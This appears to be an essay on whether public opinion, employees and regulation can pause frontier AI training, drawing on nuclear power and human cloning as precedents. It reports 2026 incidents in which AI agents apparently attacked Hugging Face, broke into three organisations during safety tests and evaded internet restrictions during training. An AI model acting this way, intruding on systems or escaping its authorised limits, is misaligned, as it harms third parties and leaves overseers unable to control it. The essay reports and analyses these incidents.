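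The penalties are also small relative to the industry's income. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, and OpenAI takes in $40 billion a year, or $1 million about every 13 minutes. A company might still comply to avoid an embarrassing public case. The reporting rules could matter more than the fines, because the incidents that interrupted training in 2026 were ones a company might have preferred to keep quiet.

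### What stopped training in 2026

OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack on Hugging Face earlier that month. On 18 August it announced that it had paused for two weeks part of the reinforcement learning used to prepare its latest models for release. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by receiving rewards for good results. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. It started releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later, so the interruption lasted only weeks.

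Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured safety tests. It stopped external cybersecurity tests and, for several weeks, paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning.

OpenAI stopped again in September, after an agent in a training run evaded its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. This time it paused all training and other work in which its most capable models use tools, and said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

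Public opinion probably played a small part in these decisions. The companies said they were responding to specific failures, and the timing fits. Polls had shown public concern about AI for years without any company stopping, whereas these pauses came within days or weeks of incidents. Executives also had strong legal and commercial reasons to act. An agent that breaks into another company's computers exposes its developer to lawsuits and possibly prosecution, and a developer that cannot control its agents will struggle to sell them to businesses.

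Hostility may still have made it riskier to carry on as normal. A company whose agents attack someone expects harsher treatment from Congress if voters already distrust the company. Senator Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI in September, but that was after the August pause, so at most the company anticipated something like it.

Employees could influence their companies more directly, because managers can't easily ignore people whose skills they need. "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter from staff at AI companies, called for slower development, and Amodei gave his September essay almost the same title. But the companies attributed their pauses to security failures. In September, Amodei and Altman promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies, but neither promised to stop training if his rivals continued. The letter probably did more to make slowing down respectable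 inside the industry than to halt any particular training run.

Miller's plan to ostracise everyone at these companies could also drive out the staff most worried about AI. Researchers who resign under pressure can no longer refuse to work on a dangerous run or report what they see. If this had happened before the letter, fewer employees would have been left to sign it.

### Nuclear power

Rising costs set back nuclear power in the United States before public fear did, although nuclear power is the usual example of a technology that fear stopped. American utilities ordered dozens of reactors in the early 1970s. Demand for electricity then grew more slowly than expected and interest rates rose, and the utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978. The accident that most frightened the public, at Three Mile Island, happened in 1979.

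The effects of public fear and cost on nuclear power are hard to separate, because frightened voters demand safety rules, which raise costs. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, found that costs rose rapidly in the United States but much less in many other countries, and fell in South Korea. Rising costs are therefore not inevitable, and American politics and regulation may explain part of the difference. Standardization may also explain part of it, since South Korea built the same designs repeatedly while the United States built many different ones.

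Public opposition could stop a nuclear plant even after it was built. On Long Island, a utility spent about $6 billion on the Shoreham reactor, but the county refused to take part in an evacuation plan, and the plant closed without operating commercially. In 1978, Austrians narrowly voted against opening their only nuclear power station, which was ready to start. Opponents of data centres are using local powers similar to those used against Shoreham, and these cases suggest that such powers can defeat well-funded projects.

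They did not stop nuclear power worldwide. France built most of its reactors while American orders were collapsing, and China is now building about half of the reactors under construction. The first AP1000, the newest large reactor from the American company Westinghouse, started up in China in 2018, five years before one started up in Georgia. China mainly wanted electricity and would probably have built reactors whatever Americans thought. A country that gives up nuclear power does not endanger itself if others keep building reactors, but people who fear superintelligence think it could kill everyone wherever a company builds it.

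### Human cloning

Human cloning is a better precedent for campaigners, because there is no verified case of a cloned baby. When scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in February 1997, the idea of copying people provoked immediate disgust. Within days, President Clinton banned federal funding for human cloning and asked private researchers to hold off. Many countries outlawed it, but Congress never passed a ban, so in much of the United States the main deterrents were stigma and the threat of regulation.

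Biology and economics helped them a lot. Dolly the sheep was the only success in 277 attempts, and a doctor cloning humans at that rate would have risked many miscarriages and children with birth defects. Infertile couples could already use in vitro fertilisation. Few people wanted a clone, and no government thought it would lose power to a rival that produced one.

The taboo on cloning was strong, but it applied only to making babies, and cloning for other purposes continued. Researchers in Oregon cloned human embryos to obtain stem cells in 2013, and a laboratory in Shanghai cloned monkeys in 2018.

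Disgust did not prevent a related experiment, in which the Chinese scientist He Jiankui secretly edited the genes of embryos that became twin girls. After he revealed this in 2018, other scientists condemned him and a Chinese court sent him to prison. One determined researcher with a modest laboratory could break the taboo, but he could not build an industry around editing embryos.

Campaigners have one advantage in that frontier training would be much harder to hide than human cloning, since it needs enormous buildings and thousands of expensive chips. But scientists could give up cloning babies and keep their other research, whereas AI companies sell their frontier models to the public and use the revenue to train the next ones. A taboo as narrow as the one on cloning babies would have to stop companies from training the next model while letting hundreds of millions of people keep using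 the current one.
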